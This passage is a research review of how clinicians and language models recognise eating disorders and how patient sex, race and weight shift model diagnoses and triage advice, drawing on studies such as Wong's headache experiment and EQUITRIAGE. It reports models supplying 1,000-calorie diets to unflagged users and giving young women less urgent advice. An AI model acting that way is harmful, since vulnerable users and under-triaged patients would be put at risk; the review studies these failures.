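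The medical risks of atypical anorexia and anorexia look similar. Sawyer and colleagues (2016) compared 42 adolescents with atypical anorexia and 118 with anorexia at a specialist clinic. In the atypical group, 24% had an abnormally slow heartbeat, compared with 33% of the anorexia group, and 43% had an unstable pulse or blood pressure on standing, compared with 38%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The atypical group had lost more weight, an average of 17.6 kg compared with 11.0 kg. Heavier teenagers may have to be sicker before anyone refers them to such a clinic, so the comparison probably overstates how ill the average person with atypical anorexia is. But it shows that someone at a normal weight can be dangerously starved.

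These patients may wait a long time for help. In Harrop's earlier interviews with 39 people who had had atypical anorexia, the average delay was more than eleven years, although volunteers for such a study may have had unusually bad experiences. The clinical guideline *Management of eating disorders for people with higher weight* includes a parent's account of how the delay can start. A 15-year-old whose BMI put her in the overweight range suggested trying some "healthy eating", and nobody was worried. Within six months she had lost more than a fifth of her body weight.

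How much should a normal or high weight reassure a clinician? In Psychiatric Times' *Recognizing Eating Disorders in All Shapes and Sizes* (2026), Molly Perlman, chief medical officer of the treatment company Monte Nido, put the share of people with eating disorders who are underweight at only 6%. Suppose 2% of everyone else is underweight, which is roughly right for American adults. Being underweight then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it is real evidence of an eating disorder. Not being underweight has a ratio of 94/98, or 0.96, which hardly changes the odds. (The 6% covers all eating disorders, including binge-eating disorder. For an illness based on restricting food, a normal weight would count for somewhat more.)

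### What clinicians recognise

Clinicians seem to treat a normal weight as strong evidence against an eating disorder. *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition* (2026), by Linardon and Messer, reports earlier results from clinicians who read about a patient severely restricting her food. When she was underweight, 47% identified an eating disorder or a possible one, and 35% recommended specialist treatment. These figures fell to 21% and 19% when she was of average weight, and to 16% and 17% when she was at a higher weight. Clinicians missed even the textbook underweight patient more than half the time, so stereotypes about weight are not the only problem.

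Part of the gap in diagnosis between underweight and heavier patients may come from which label clinicians choose. In *What's Weight Got to Do With It?*, mental health trainees diagnosed anorexia or atypical anorexia more often in an underweight client than in a heavier one with the same symptoms. The gap disappeared when the researchers also counted diagnoses of "other specified" eating disorders, a broader category. Many trainees had apparently recognized the heavier client's eating disorder but given it a less specific label.

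*Clinicians' confidence in diagnosing atypical anorexia nervosa* tested clinicians who already work with eating disorders, using twelve short vignettes that varied the patient's weight loss and current weight. When the patient had lost 5% and was still at a normal or high weight, the clinicians did not clearly distinguish atypical anorexia from an "unspecified" disorder, a diagnosis that tends to be dismissed as less serious. The DSM requires "significant" weight loss but leaves each clinician to decide how much that is.

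The result most relevant to triage comes from a dissertation, *The impact of client weight and ethnicity on counselors' evaluation*, in which counsellors rated a client's problem as more severe and were more likely to recommend a medical follow-up when she weighed less. *Weight stereotypes in eating disorder recognition* (2025) found a similar pattern among 180 members of the public. They read about three women with different eating disorders, and were more likely to see a problem and suggest treatment when the woman was underweight. Friends and family often decide whether someone sees a doctor at all, so a clinician may never see the cases they miss.

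Race can have a similar effect. Gordon and colleagues (2006) gave 91 clinicians the same account of a young woman's disordered eating and changed only her race. The share who called her eating a problem was 44% when she was white, 41% when she was Hispanic and 17% when she was Black. Only about 30 clinicians read each version, so the figures are imprecise, but the drop for the Black woman is large. Gaps in training may partly explain it. In a survey of 92 medical residents cited in *Assessing eating disorder education in U.S. medical schools*, 28% felt confident diagnosing disordered eating, and 69% reported knowing too little about eating disorders in sexual, gender, racial or ethnic minorities.

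The evidence about men comes more from case histories, like that of the Spanish patient, and from men's own reports. Räisänen and Hunt (2014) interviewed young men who had been slow to recognise their symptoms because they thought eating disorders happened to girls.

Heavier patients also report that clinicians encouraged the illness. The review *Weight bias in mental health settings* describes a survey by Chen and Gonzales of 142 former eating disorder patients with a BMI above 25. Of those who had restricted their food, 28% agreed that their providers had overlooked or disregarded the restriction. Across the whole sample, 46% agreed that providers had recommended dieting when the patient had come about something other than weight. These figures rely on patients' memories, not audited records, but telling someone with anorexia to diet is a more serious error than missing the diagnosis because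 it makes the illness worse.

### ChatGPT-4 and the men who used to be women

Schnepper and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether a language model treats men with eating disorders differently. They took 30 vignettes from published papers, 22 about anorexia and 8 about bulimia. Only two of the original patients were men. The researchers wrote four versions of each vignette, making the patient a man or a woman living with a male or a female partner, for a total of 120. ChatGPT-4 then completed the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire and a quality-of-life questionnaire three times for each version, as if it were a clinical psychologist.

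Eating disorder severity came out about the same for men (5.65 out of 6) and women (5.61). Mental quality of life, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better, was 12.8 for men and 15.1 for women. The researchers call this gap a bias because they know of no evidence that men with these illnesses are worse off.

The bias is small and may not be real. The gap was 2.3 points, just below the 3 to 9 points used in earlier work as the smallest difference a patient would notice. Its P value was .04, but the researchers tested six effects (gender, orientation and their combination, on two questionnaires). If none of the six were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about one in four. The equal severity scores are not very informative either, because they were about 1.6 points higher than those of real patients and close to the top of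 the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear.

More importantly, the experiment could not have detected a missed case, because ChatGPT-4 never had to work out what was wrong. In 14 of the 30 vignettes, the researchers added a statement that the patient had anorexia, because only the title of the original paper made the diagnosis clear. They also removed details of menstruation, which don't apply to men, and some heights and weights that would have been implausible for a man. These changes make sense for comparing severity, but they took out some of the cues that make a woman's case look typical.

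The men in these vignettes also had women's symptoms, since 28 of the 30 were originally written as women. An experiment like this can detect a belief that men rarely get eating disorders, at least if the diagnosis is left open, but it can't show whether a model overlooks the rigid dieting and training of a man who wants to be more muscular.

### When models have to name the illness

Two experiments from 2026 did not tell the models the diagnosis. Linardon and Messer gave ChatGPT-5.4 the vignette about food restriction, varied the person's weight across three levels, and asked what the problem was. ChatGPT identified an eating disorder or a possible one in every answer at low and average weight and in 90% of answers at higher weight. It recommended specialist treatment every time. Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 did about as well.

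On this case, current models clearly did better than the clinicians and showed little of their weight bias. With 20 runs at each weight, 90% would mean two misses, which could easily be chance. But repeating one vignette 20 times only measures how consistently a model handles that one patient, and it may still get other patients wrong. The vignette also came from earlier research, so the models might have seen it in training.

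McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, used many more cases and got more mixed results. They wrote 1,152 vignettes that opened with the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and home area, and asked ten models for the single most likely diagnosis. Half of the vignettes were clear cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed it in essentially all of them, regardless of the patient's description. The other half were ambiguous, and the models' diagnoses depended heavily on the description.

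| Patient in the ambiguous vignettes | Anorexia | Depression | Any other diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| Women | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| White | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Black | 16% | 62% | 22% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% | 22% |

The models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women, seemingly contrary to the stereotype. But the last column includes other eating disorders, such as atypical anorexia and avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, in which people eat too little for reasons unrelated to their weight or shape. If these make up most of that column, the models recognised an eating disorder of some kind more often in women. The models also diagnosed depression more often in men, and that is the answer most likely to send a patient to the wrong clinic.

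The result is clearer for Black and Latine patients. Even if every answer in the last column were an eating disorder, the models would have recognised one in at most 38% of Black patients and 29% of Latine patients, compared with up to 75% of white patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 7 of 720 answers about Latine men but in 46% of answers about Asian patients, so a stereotype that people with anorexia are white cannot fully explain the results.

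The experiment by McCalla and colleagues shows that race and gender changed the models' diagnoses, but not that the models were right about white patients and wrong about Black ones. The patient in the ambiguous vignette they print has a poor appetite, flat mood and a recent source of stress, denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and has no apparent problem with body image. Many clinicians would reasonably diagnose depression.

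The prompt also gave anorexia as one of three examples of a diagnosis, which may have made the models more likely to suggest it. None of the vignettes gave a BMI, so the experiment did not test body size. The models were fairly old, and included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o but not GPT-5, which was already out when the researchers collected most of the answers in October 2025.

### When the user only asks for a diet

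People with eating disorders often ask how to lose weight rather than what is wrong with them. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) put 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders to three open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Most runs began with a short user profile that gave two of three facts: race, gender and BMI (low or high). Claude graded the replies for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behaviour, and the grades made up a safety score out of 100.

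Body size made by far the largest difference. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher when the user had a low BMI than when a user with a high BMI asked the same question. The third model, Qwen, scored 25 points higher. Women got safer replies than men, and white users got safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were mostly under five points. Openly mentioning an eating disorder raised scores by 10 to 14 points, so having a low rather than a high BMI made at least as much difference.

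Some of that extra care is justified, because someone who is already underweight and wants to lose more weight is in more immediate danger, and doctors often advise heavier people to lose weight. But these questions came from an eating disorder forum and often used its jargon, so the heavier users were giving the same warning signs. Claude's grading probably doesn't explain the gap. Claude saw the profiles too, but if it shared the stereotype, it would presumably judge the same advice more harshly when the user was thin, which would shrink the gap. A clinician who checked a sample of replies without profiles agreed with Claude's rating 74% of the time, and in most of the disagreements Claude had rated the reply as safer than the clinician did.

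*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models with 11,712 prompts. When a user who had not mentioned an illness asked for a day's meals of at most 1,000 calories, the models complied without any refusal in 84% to 100% of cases. Replies also varied with the user's gender, but the clinician's review did not support gender alone as an explanation. The prompts never mentioned body size. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Linardon and Messer. The two studies tested different models, and a model that can identify an eating disorder when asked for a diagnosis may still provide a restrictive diet on request.

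Other work finds similar stereotypes in what models write and draw. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for eating disorders*, analysed AI replies to 3,634 Reddit posts about eating disorders and identified implicit weight bias as one of the harms. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT-5 was asked for realistic pictures of people with anorexia, bulimia and binge-eating disorder, every picture showed a young white woman. When the prompt asked the model to avoid clichés, the people were more varied in age, sex, race and build.

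### A test that would settle more of it

None of these experiments leaves the diagnosis open and also includes a range of body sizes, symptoms typical of men, and a question about how urgently to seek care. A better test could start with complaints that eating disorders cause but that don't immediately suggest one, such as fainting, constipation or always feeling cold. Each vignette would include the loss of a fifth of the caller's body weight, and the caller would ask only what to do and how soon. The versions would differ in the caller's sex, their current weight, and whether they wanted to be thin or muscular.

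Changing only the caller's sex would show whether the model's prior about men affects its answer. Changing the goal from thinness to muscle would show whether it undervalues symptoms that are more common in men. The test would need callers with the same complaints but a different cause, or a model could get a perfect score by flagging an eating disorder in everyone. Clinicians would have to agree beforehand on how urgently each caller needs care. The model should be able to ask questions before answering, because many of these patients won't mention how they eat unless asked.

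## Do language models exaggerate who gets which disease?

The eating disorder experiments gave a model a description of a patient and looked at its diagnosis. In other tests, researchers name a disease and have the model invent the patient. One invented patient reveals little, but if a model writes 1,000 cases of the same disease, researchers can count how many of the patients are women, or Black, and compare those shares with those among real patients with that disease.

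In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe patients with 18 conditions. Some, such as COVID-19, are about equally common across groups, and others, such as multiple sclerosis, are not. For each condition they sent ten differently worded prompts, 100 times each. Women and people of African ancestry are at higher risk of sarcoidosis, in which clumps of inflamed cells form in the lungs and other organs. Of GPT-4's 1,000 sarcoidosis patients, 966 were Black, 835 were women and 810 were both. Of the 935 rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender it gave, 911 were women. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men.

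The arthritis figures work out to 38 women for each man, but the real ratio is nearer three to one. A triage tool that used the first ratio as its prior could underestimate a man's odds of arthritis by a factor of about 13. The figures don't show whether GPT-4 would use such a ratio in triage.

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The two models were told that the patients were American and produced 36,000 cases. Docking and colleagues counted a group as seriously misrepresented if its share was more than 20 percentage points off.

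| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with at least one race off by more than 20 points | 67% | 78% | 89% |
| Conditions with gender off by more than 20 points | 67% | 56% | 67% |
| Median excess of Black patients, in points | 15 | 44 | 31 |

The models consistently exaggerated the share of patients from whichever gender was in the majority. Two of the 18 conditions, prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, occur in only one sex, so the models had little chance to get the gender wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was off by more than 20 points in 12 of the other 16.

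The newer models look worse than GPT-4 on race, but Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier study and did not rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts, so it is safer to conclude that reasoning brought no improvement. Both reasoning models date from early 2025 and are well behind current ones. The 18 conditions don't include eating disorders, heart attacks or strokes.

### Guessing a patient's sex

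Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, hid the patient's sex and had models guess it. They used 50 clinician-written vignettes from 44 specialties, all cases in which the same findings should lead to the same initial diagnoses in men and women. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model labelled each patient male or female ten times at each of three temperatures. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers.)

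At the middle temperature, GPT-4o mini chose "female" in 70% of answers, DeepSeek in 61%, Claude in 59% and Gemini in about 36%. Every model labelled every psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology case female, and every cardiology and urology case male. But the 50 vignettes cover 44 specialties, so most specialties have only one, and these 100% rates may come from running the same one or two cases repeatedly. The paper's discussion also contradicts its results by naming cardiology as a specialty that models often labelled female.

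The models also had no way to indicate uncertainty, so a model that puts the chance of a woman at 55% may answer "female" every time. When Tsintsiper and colleagues allowed the models to abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, Claude did in 84% of answers, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. This removed most of the skew from two models. Gemini, which had favoured men almost two to one, now chose each sex in 10% of answers, and DeepSeek chose women in 22% and men in 20%. Claude still chose women three times as often as men.

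Some models still guess when they can give a neutral answer. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine open-weight models would guess patients' gender from facts such as occupation, marital status and smoking in 958 French hospital records. The models answered on a seven-point scale with "uncertain" in the middle. The Qwen models mostly avoided guessing, while the smaller Llama model confidently guessed "male". Versions tuned on medical text were slightly more biased than the originals. Five of nine human volunteers also relied on stereotypes.

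In their last experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses. At the middle temperature, the lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of vignettes for DeepSeek and Gemini, 66% for Claude and 78% for GPT-4o mini. They interpret this as a sex bias that remains when models decline to guess a patient's sex.

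The experiment can't show how much of that difference comes from sex. Models rarely give exactly the same list twice, and the paper doesn't report how often two lists for the same sex differ. Randomness probably explains a good deal of the difference. A higher temperature only adds randomness, yet going from the lowest temperature to the highest raised GPT-4o mini's figure from 62% to 90% and Claude's from 54% to 80%. The other two models' figures dipped slightly at middle temperatures before rising. The lists also overlapped heavily, with roughly one diagnosis in five changing, or less. Running the male version of each vignette another ten times would show how much the lists differ when sex stays the same.

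### How training text can teach the wrong figure

Language models learn by predicting text, so they learn how often writers describe women with a disease, which may not match how often women have it. Suppose three-quarters of the people with a disease are women, and 20 textbook authors each write one teaching case about the most common kind of patient. All 20 cases will be about women, and a model that learns these books perfectly will predict a woman every time, even though no author was wrong about the disease. Missed diagnoses skew published cases further, just as they skew recorded prevalence.

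Tsintsiper and colleagues think stereotyped text of this kind explains their psychiatry result. Depression and anxiety are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, and they argue that this difference can't explain why models labelled every case female. But models with accurate priors could also label every case female if they gave the likelier answer each time.

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched a large open collection of web pages, books and papers like those used to train language models. They counted how often writers named each group within a 100-word stretch around each mention of the same 18 diseases. Only about 8% of mentions had a racial term nearby. Of those terms, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population. That share may be high partly because writers often don't mention race when the patient is white, and because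 "black" is also a colour.

These counts did not reliably predict which patients GPT-4 invented. The text slightly overrepresented Black people with high blood pressure, while GPT-4's cases massively overrepresented them. The text underrepresented Hispanic people with tuberculosis, but GPT-4's cases overrepresented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that models may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or link a group to a disease indirectly, for example through poverty.

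*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined the probabilities models assign to sentences instead of their finished answers. Each sentence stated that patients with a given disease are usually from a given group. The study used these probabilities to rank the groups for each disease, then compared the rankings with the training text and, for 15 diseases, with US prevalence. The models' rankings tended to follow the text and often disagreed with the prevalence figures. Later training meant to make the models better behaved changed little. Rankings can't show exaggeration, though, because a model that treats lupus as slightly more common in women ranks the sexes the same way as one that treats it as never occurring in men.

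Docking and colleagues read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote out for 20 cases and found that the model justified its choice of patient with phrases such as "more prevalent in" but never with figures. They suggest that spelling out these associations may strengthen the stereotype. That is possible, but sarcoidosis is more prevalent in Black people, and a doctor who needed one good example might reason the same way.

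### A typical patient is not a probability

A professor who knows exactly how common rheumatoid arthritis is in women and men might still describe a woman when a student asks for an example. If 1,000 students ask separately, they may all hear about a woman, even though the professor's prior is correct.

Language models do much the same even when the prompt gives the right proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and ran the prompt 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was evidently using the instruction. When they asked it to describe the whole distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Rewording the prompt barely helped, and models did worse after being trained to follow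 instructions than before. None of these tests was medical, but I see no reason why invented patients would be an exception. The same tendency would explain why the models in the disease test always exaggerated the majority gender.

It is also hard to learn much from telling a model to use the real figures, because each run produces only one patient. Following the instruction means making a random draw, which these models do badly even when they have the right numbers. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider each disease's actual demographics, and the demographics of the patients it described hardly changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it wrote too many women and Black patients for every disease. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, instructed five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to follow US racial distributions for ten diseases, and all five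 departed from them on every disease.

Training may fix poor sampling. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that one to three hours of training on a single graphics processor, or the equivalent, makes models substantially better at sampling from the distributions they state. If a model trained this way still made almost every arthritis patient a woman, poor sampling would be a much weaker explanation.

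Models also seem to exaggerate how ill typical patients are. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compares 28,800 simulated responses from four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, with a US national health survey. The simulated scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point depression scale for every group that could be checked. Because the error appears in all of these groups, it looks more like a tendency to write textbook cases of depression than a stereotype about any one group.

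The professor's habit doesn't explain the results for race. Black people are 12% of the US population, so even if high blood pressure were twice as common in them as in other people, they would be only about 21% of those who have it. A model that always described the most common patient would never describe a Black one. Yet GPT-4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all described too many Black patients with high blood pressure. They seem to choose the patient most distinctive of the disease, from a group that is more common among people with it than among people without it. This is very close to how Bordalo and colleagues define a stereotype. So the results for race are good evidence that the models have learned stereotyped associations, though they don't show what probability of disease a model would give a particular patient.

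The invented cases could do harm even if those probabilities are fine. Zack and colleagues point out that teachers may use them to train students, and developers may use them to train other models. The model would then have the same role as the 20 textbook authors, but it can write thousands of cases.

### Asking for the number

A more direct approach is to ask a model how common a disease is. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 21 such questions in late 2023, including some about particular age groups or sexes. ChatGPT-4 was right, or within 10%, in 32 of 42 answers. So GPT-4 could often give published figures fairly well, even though the arthritis patients it generated that same year were almost all female. However, the questions covered only four diseases and didn't test whether the model exaggerates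 the gap between groups.

Triage depends on how likely a disease is in a particular patient. HealthITAnalytics' *Large Language Models May Improve Clinician Diagnostic Performance* describes a study in which ChatGPT-4 estimated the probabilities of diagnoses before and after laboratory tests, and sometimes did better than clinicians. To test whether a model's initial estimates reflect stereotypes, researchers could ask it for similar probabilities and change only the patient's group.

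A researcher would have to test for exaggeration in two ways, because a model may state one prior and use another. In the invented triage service, 4% of male callers and 12% of female callers have an eating disorder, so a woman's odds are 3.3 times a man's. The researcher would first ask the model for those two percentages. Suppose it gets them right. In separate conversations, the researcher would then describe the same ambiguous symptoms in a man and in a woman, and ask for the probability of an eating disorder. If the symptoms are equally strong evidence in both, the woman's odds should still be 3.3 times the man's. If the model answers 45% for the woman and 6.8% for the man, her odds are 11 times his, and the model is either using an exaggerated prior or giving the man's symptoms too little weight. Repeating the test with different symptoms would help to tell which, since an exaggerated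 prior would inflate the ratio by about the same factor each time.

The evidence so far suggests that the patients a model invents are a poor guide to how it diagnoses. Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, changing only the patient's race or gender. In seven cases, this significantly changed where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis, but it did not consistently rank a disease higher for the groups in which the disease is more common, as a model relying on exaggerated priors would. One case described a sexually active teenager whose sore throat was caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 64% of Hispanic men and 64% of Asian men. For the rest of those men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first.

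Xing and Gouliev found a similar mismatch when they changed the patient's race in ten emergency cases. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences in how they ranked the main diagnoses, although the patients they generated were far from representative. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the least representative patients of the five models but showed only two significant differences in ranking. Grok 3 showed eight, although it placed in the middle for how representative its patients were.

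## Do these beliefs change the diagnosis and the urgency a patient is given?

If a disease drops from first to third on a model's list of diagnoses, the patient isn't harmed as long as the advice stays the same. Few experiments record both the diagnosis and the advice. Wong did, for a single complaint, and found very large differences between young men and young women.

Each message in this experiment described a patient who had had a constant headache for two weeks that painkillers didn't help, blurry vision, nausea most mornings, and sometimes spots before the eyes. Together these symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. Each message ended with the patient's age (25, 38 or 65) and whether they were a man or a woman, except for one version that gave only the age, 38. Wong ran each of the seven versions 30 times through Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models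 had to name a diagnosis, rate its severity from 1 to 10, and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash: sent to emergency room | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
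| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Claude sent 29 of the 30 young men to the emergency room and 2 of the 30 young women, a difference that chance can't explain. Gemini sent seven men and no women at age 25, but this gap is less certain. Its P value of .011 passes Wong's correction for three comparisons but would fail a correction for all nine comparisons the paper reports. Gemini's gap at 38 would pass either correction. The gap was gone at 65, but Claude and GPT sent everyone of that age to the emergency room, so no gap could appear in their results.

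The severity ratings hardly differed, averaging from 7 to 9 across all the models and versions. So the models rated the young women's illness as serious but still gave them less urgent advice.

### Does the diagnosis explain the advice?

Wong's explanation is "diagnostic substitution", in which a model settles on idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) when the patient is a young woman and gives her the urgency that goes with it. When the patient is a man, on this account, the model gives more weight to a tumour or other mass, which doctors have to rule out quickly. In IIH, pressure builds up inside the skull without a tumour or other identifiable cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Doctors usually manage it outside hospital, although it can permanently damage sight.

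Wong reports how often the models named each diagnosis, so it is possible to check whether the advice followed the diagnosis. Gemini fits best. The more often it named IIH for a version of the patient, the less often it sent that patient to the emergency room:

| Patient | Gemini named IIH | Gemini mentioned a mass | Sent to emergency room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 25 and 38 | 100% | 87% | 0% |
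| Gender not stated, 38 | 93% | 93% | 17% |
| Man, 25 | 77% | 97% | 23% |
| Man, 38 | 27% | 100% | 33% |
| Man, 65 | 0% | 97% | 90% |
| Woman, 65 | 0% | 73% | 90% |

Even here, diagnosis and urgency match only loosely. At age 38, Gemini gave 22 of the 30 men a diagnosis other than IIH but sent only 10 men to the emergency room, so at least 12 men with another diagnosis got an ordinary appointment. Whether Gemini mentioned a mass explains very little of the difference in urgency. It mentioned one for most young women and least often for women aged 65, nearly all of whom it sent to the emergency room.

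Claude's results fit this explanation less well. It named IIH in every answer for 25-year-olds of both sexes, so naming IIH can't explain the difference between the men and the women. It also listed a mass for 97% of the young men, which may explain it, but Wong gives no matching figure for the young women. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of the 38-year-old women and sent all of them to the emergency room. Wong suggests that the patient's age overrode the diagnosis by then. That may be right, but it means that an IIH diagnosis doesn't lower the urgency by itself.

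For GPT-5.4-mini, the diagnosis can explain only part of the gap between how often it sent young men and young women to the emergency room. The model named IIH for 20 of the 30 women and 16 of the 30 men. If that diagnosis alone decided the advice, the gap would be at most 13 percentage points, but it was 60. The model also mentioned a mass for ten men and no women. Even if it sent all ten to the emergency room for that reason, that would explain only ten of the 18 additional men it sent there.

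The patient's sex clearly changed the advice, and in Gemini at least it changed the diagnosis too. Diagnostic substitution is a good explanation for the change in Gemini's advice and a partial one for GPT's, but it's unclear whether it explains Claude's. Wong has released the raw answers, so someone could settle more of this by checking whether answers that named IIH were less urgent than other answers for patients of the same age and sex.

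### Would an accurate belief justify the gap?

The models are right that IIH is more common in young women, but that doesn't mean young women can wait. In an invented example, for every 12 young people whose symptoms have a harmless cause, there is one with a tumour or clot. IIH adds one more person among the men and seven among the women. A man then has a 7% chance of a tumour or clot and a 7% chance of IIH, while a woman's chances are 5% and 35%.

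Her tumour risk is a little lower, because IIH accounts for more of the women with these symptoms. But her chance of one of the two serious conditions is 40%, against 14% for the man. If a delay endangers the sight of someone with IIH, as Wong believes, an accurate prior is a reason to see her sooner. If people with IIH could safely wait a week, urgency would depend only on the risk of a tumour or clot, and the difference between 5% and 7% would justify different advice only if the threshold for acting fell between them.

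No clinician judged the case, so Claude may have under-triaged nearly all the young women or over-triaged nearly all the young men. The three choices also make the gap look somewhat larger than it was, because many of the answers that recommended an appointment called for an urgent or prompt evaluation. This was only one complaint, and others might produce no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

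The experiment also can't separate two possible causes. The models may have estimated a lower risk for the young women, or they may have required a higher risk before sending a woman to hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could distinguish these. It queries a model separately for the probability that a patient needs emergency care and for its advice, then calculates the action threshold that best reproduces the advice. If the threshold were the same for Wong's young men and women but the probabilities differed, the cause would be the model's beliefs about disease.

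The models also had to answer immediately, without asking questions. Wong thinks that a model able to ask about the patient's weight and medicines might rely less on gender. This seems plausible, since both are relevant to IIH. However, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gave models a triage case step by step and found that they stuck too closely to the opening complaint. This is only weak evidence that models would keep a first impression based on sex after asking further questions, because the experiment was about the complaint rather than the patient's sex.

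### Thousands of patients, much smaller gaps

Unlike Wong, who ran one patient many times, Young and Matthews ran each version of 9,346 vignettes once in EQUITRIAGE. The vignettes came from Boston emergency records and were spread evenly over eight kinds of complaint. Five models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level to two versions of each vignette, one with a woman's name and gender and one with a man's. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two versions received different levels. To measure which gender the flips disadvantaged, Young and Matthews divided the number that gave the woman the less urgent level by the number that gave it to the man.

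| Model | Flip rate | Ratio (above 1 means women under-triaged more often) | Net difference, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4% against women |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7% against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5% against women |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5% against men |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8% against men |

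The last column is calculated from the other two. For DeepSeek, the woman fared worse in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%, a net difference of 4.4 percentage points. The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral are close enough to 1 that the differences could be due to chance. Nemotron's ratio is as close to 1 as Mistral's, but Nemotron flips so often that its net difference against men is as large as Gemini's against women.

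Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender, but this is doubtful for three of them. Their reason is that every flip rate is above the 5% they had decided in advance to attribute to chance. But a model may change its answer even when the prompt stays the same, and they measured how often this happens, called the noise floor, only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated answers differed. Another of their prompts removed the patient's name, age and gender, which should make the two versions of each pair identical. DeepSeek still gave different levels in 11.9% of those pairs, Mistral in 13.5% and Nemotron in 63.5%. These rates are about as high as the ones in the table, or higher, so most of these three models' flips probably have nothing to do with gender. Gemini's rate fell to 0.5% and GPT-4.1-Nano's to 4.8%, so the effect of gender and name on these two models seems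 well above the noise.

Noise should hurt men and women equally often, even in the other three models, so it can't produce DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15. DeepSeek's tilt against women is therefore real, even though most of its flips may be noise. The net difference is a better guide than the flip rate because random flips in the two directions cancel out.

In both DeepSeek and Gemini, the difference between men and women was largest for chest pain. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 chest pain pairs and the man in only 10, and Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. Young and Matthews had expected a similarly large gap for psychiatric complaints, but the ratios there were only 1.45 and 1.20. A belief that heart attacks are a man's disease would produce this pattern, but so might an accurate estimate of how often each sex has them. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when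 the recorded gap between men and women depends on the laboratory's troponin limit, as it did in Edinburgh.

The pattern by age is the reverse of that in Wong's experiment, where a later version of Gemini disadvantaged only the younger women. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45, 1.66 for those from 45 to 64, and 2.13 for those 65 and over, and GPT-4.1-Nano's also rose with age. The two results are compatible if the models associate particular complaints with harmless or less urgent causes at particular ages, rather than holding a general belief that women are less ill. IIH would be such a cause for a young woman with a headache. Young and Matthews suggest muscle pain or anxiety for an older woman with acute symptoms. This is a guess, since the models in EQUITRIAGE gave an urgency level and a brief justification, not a list of diagnoses.

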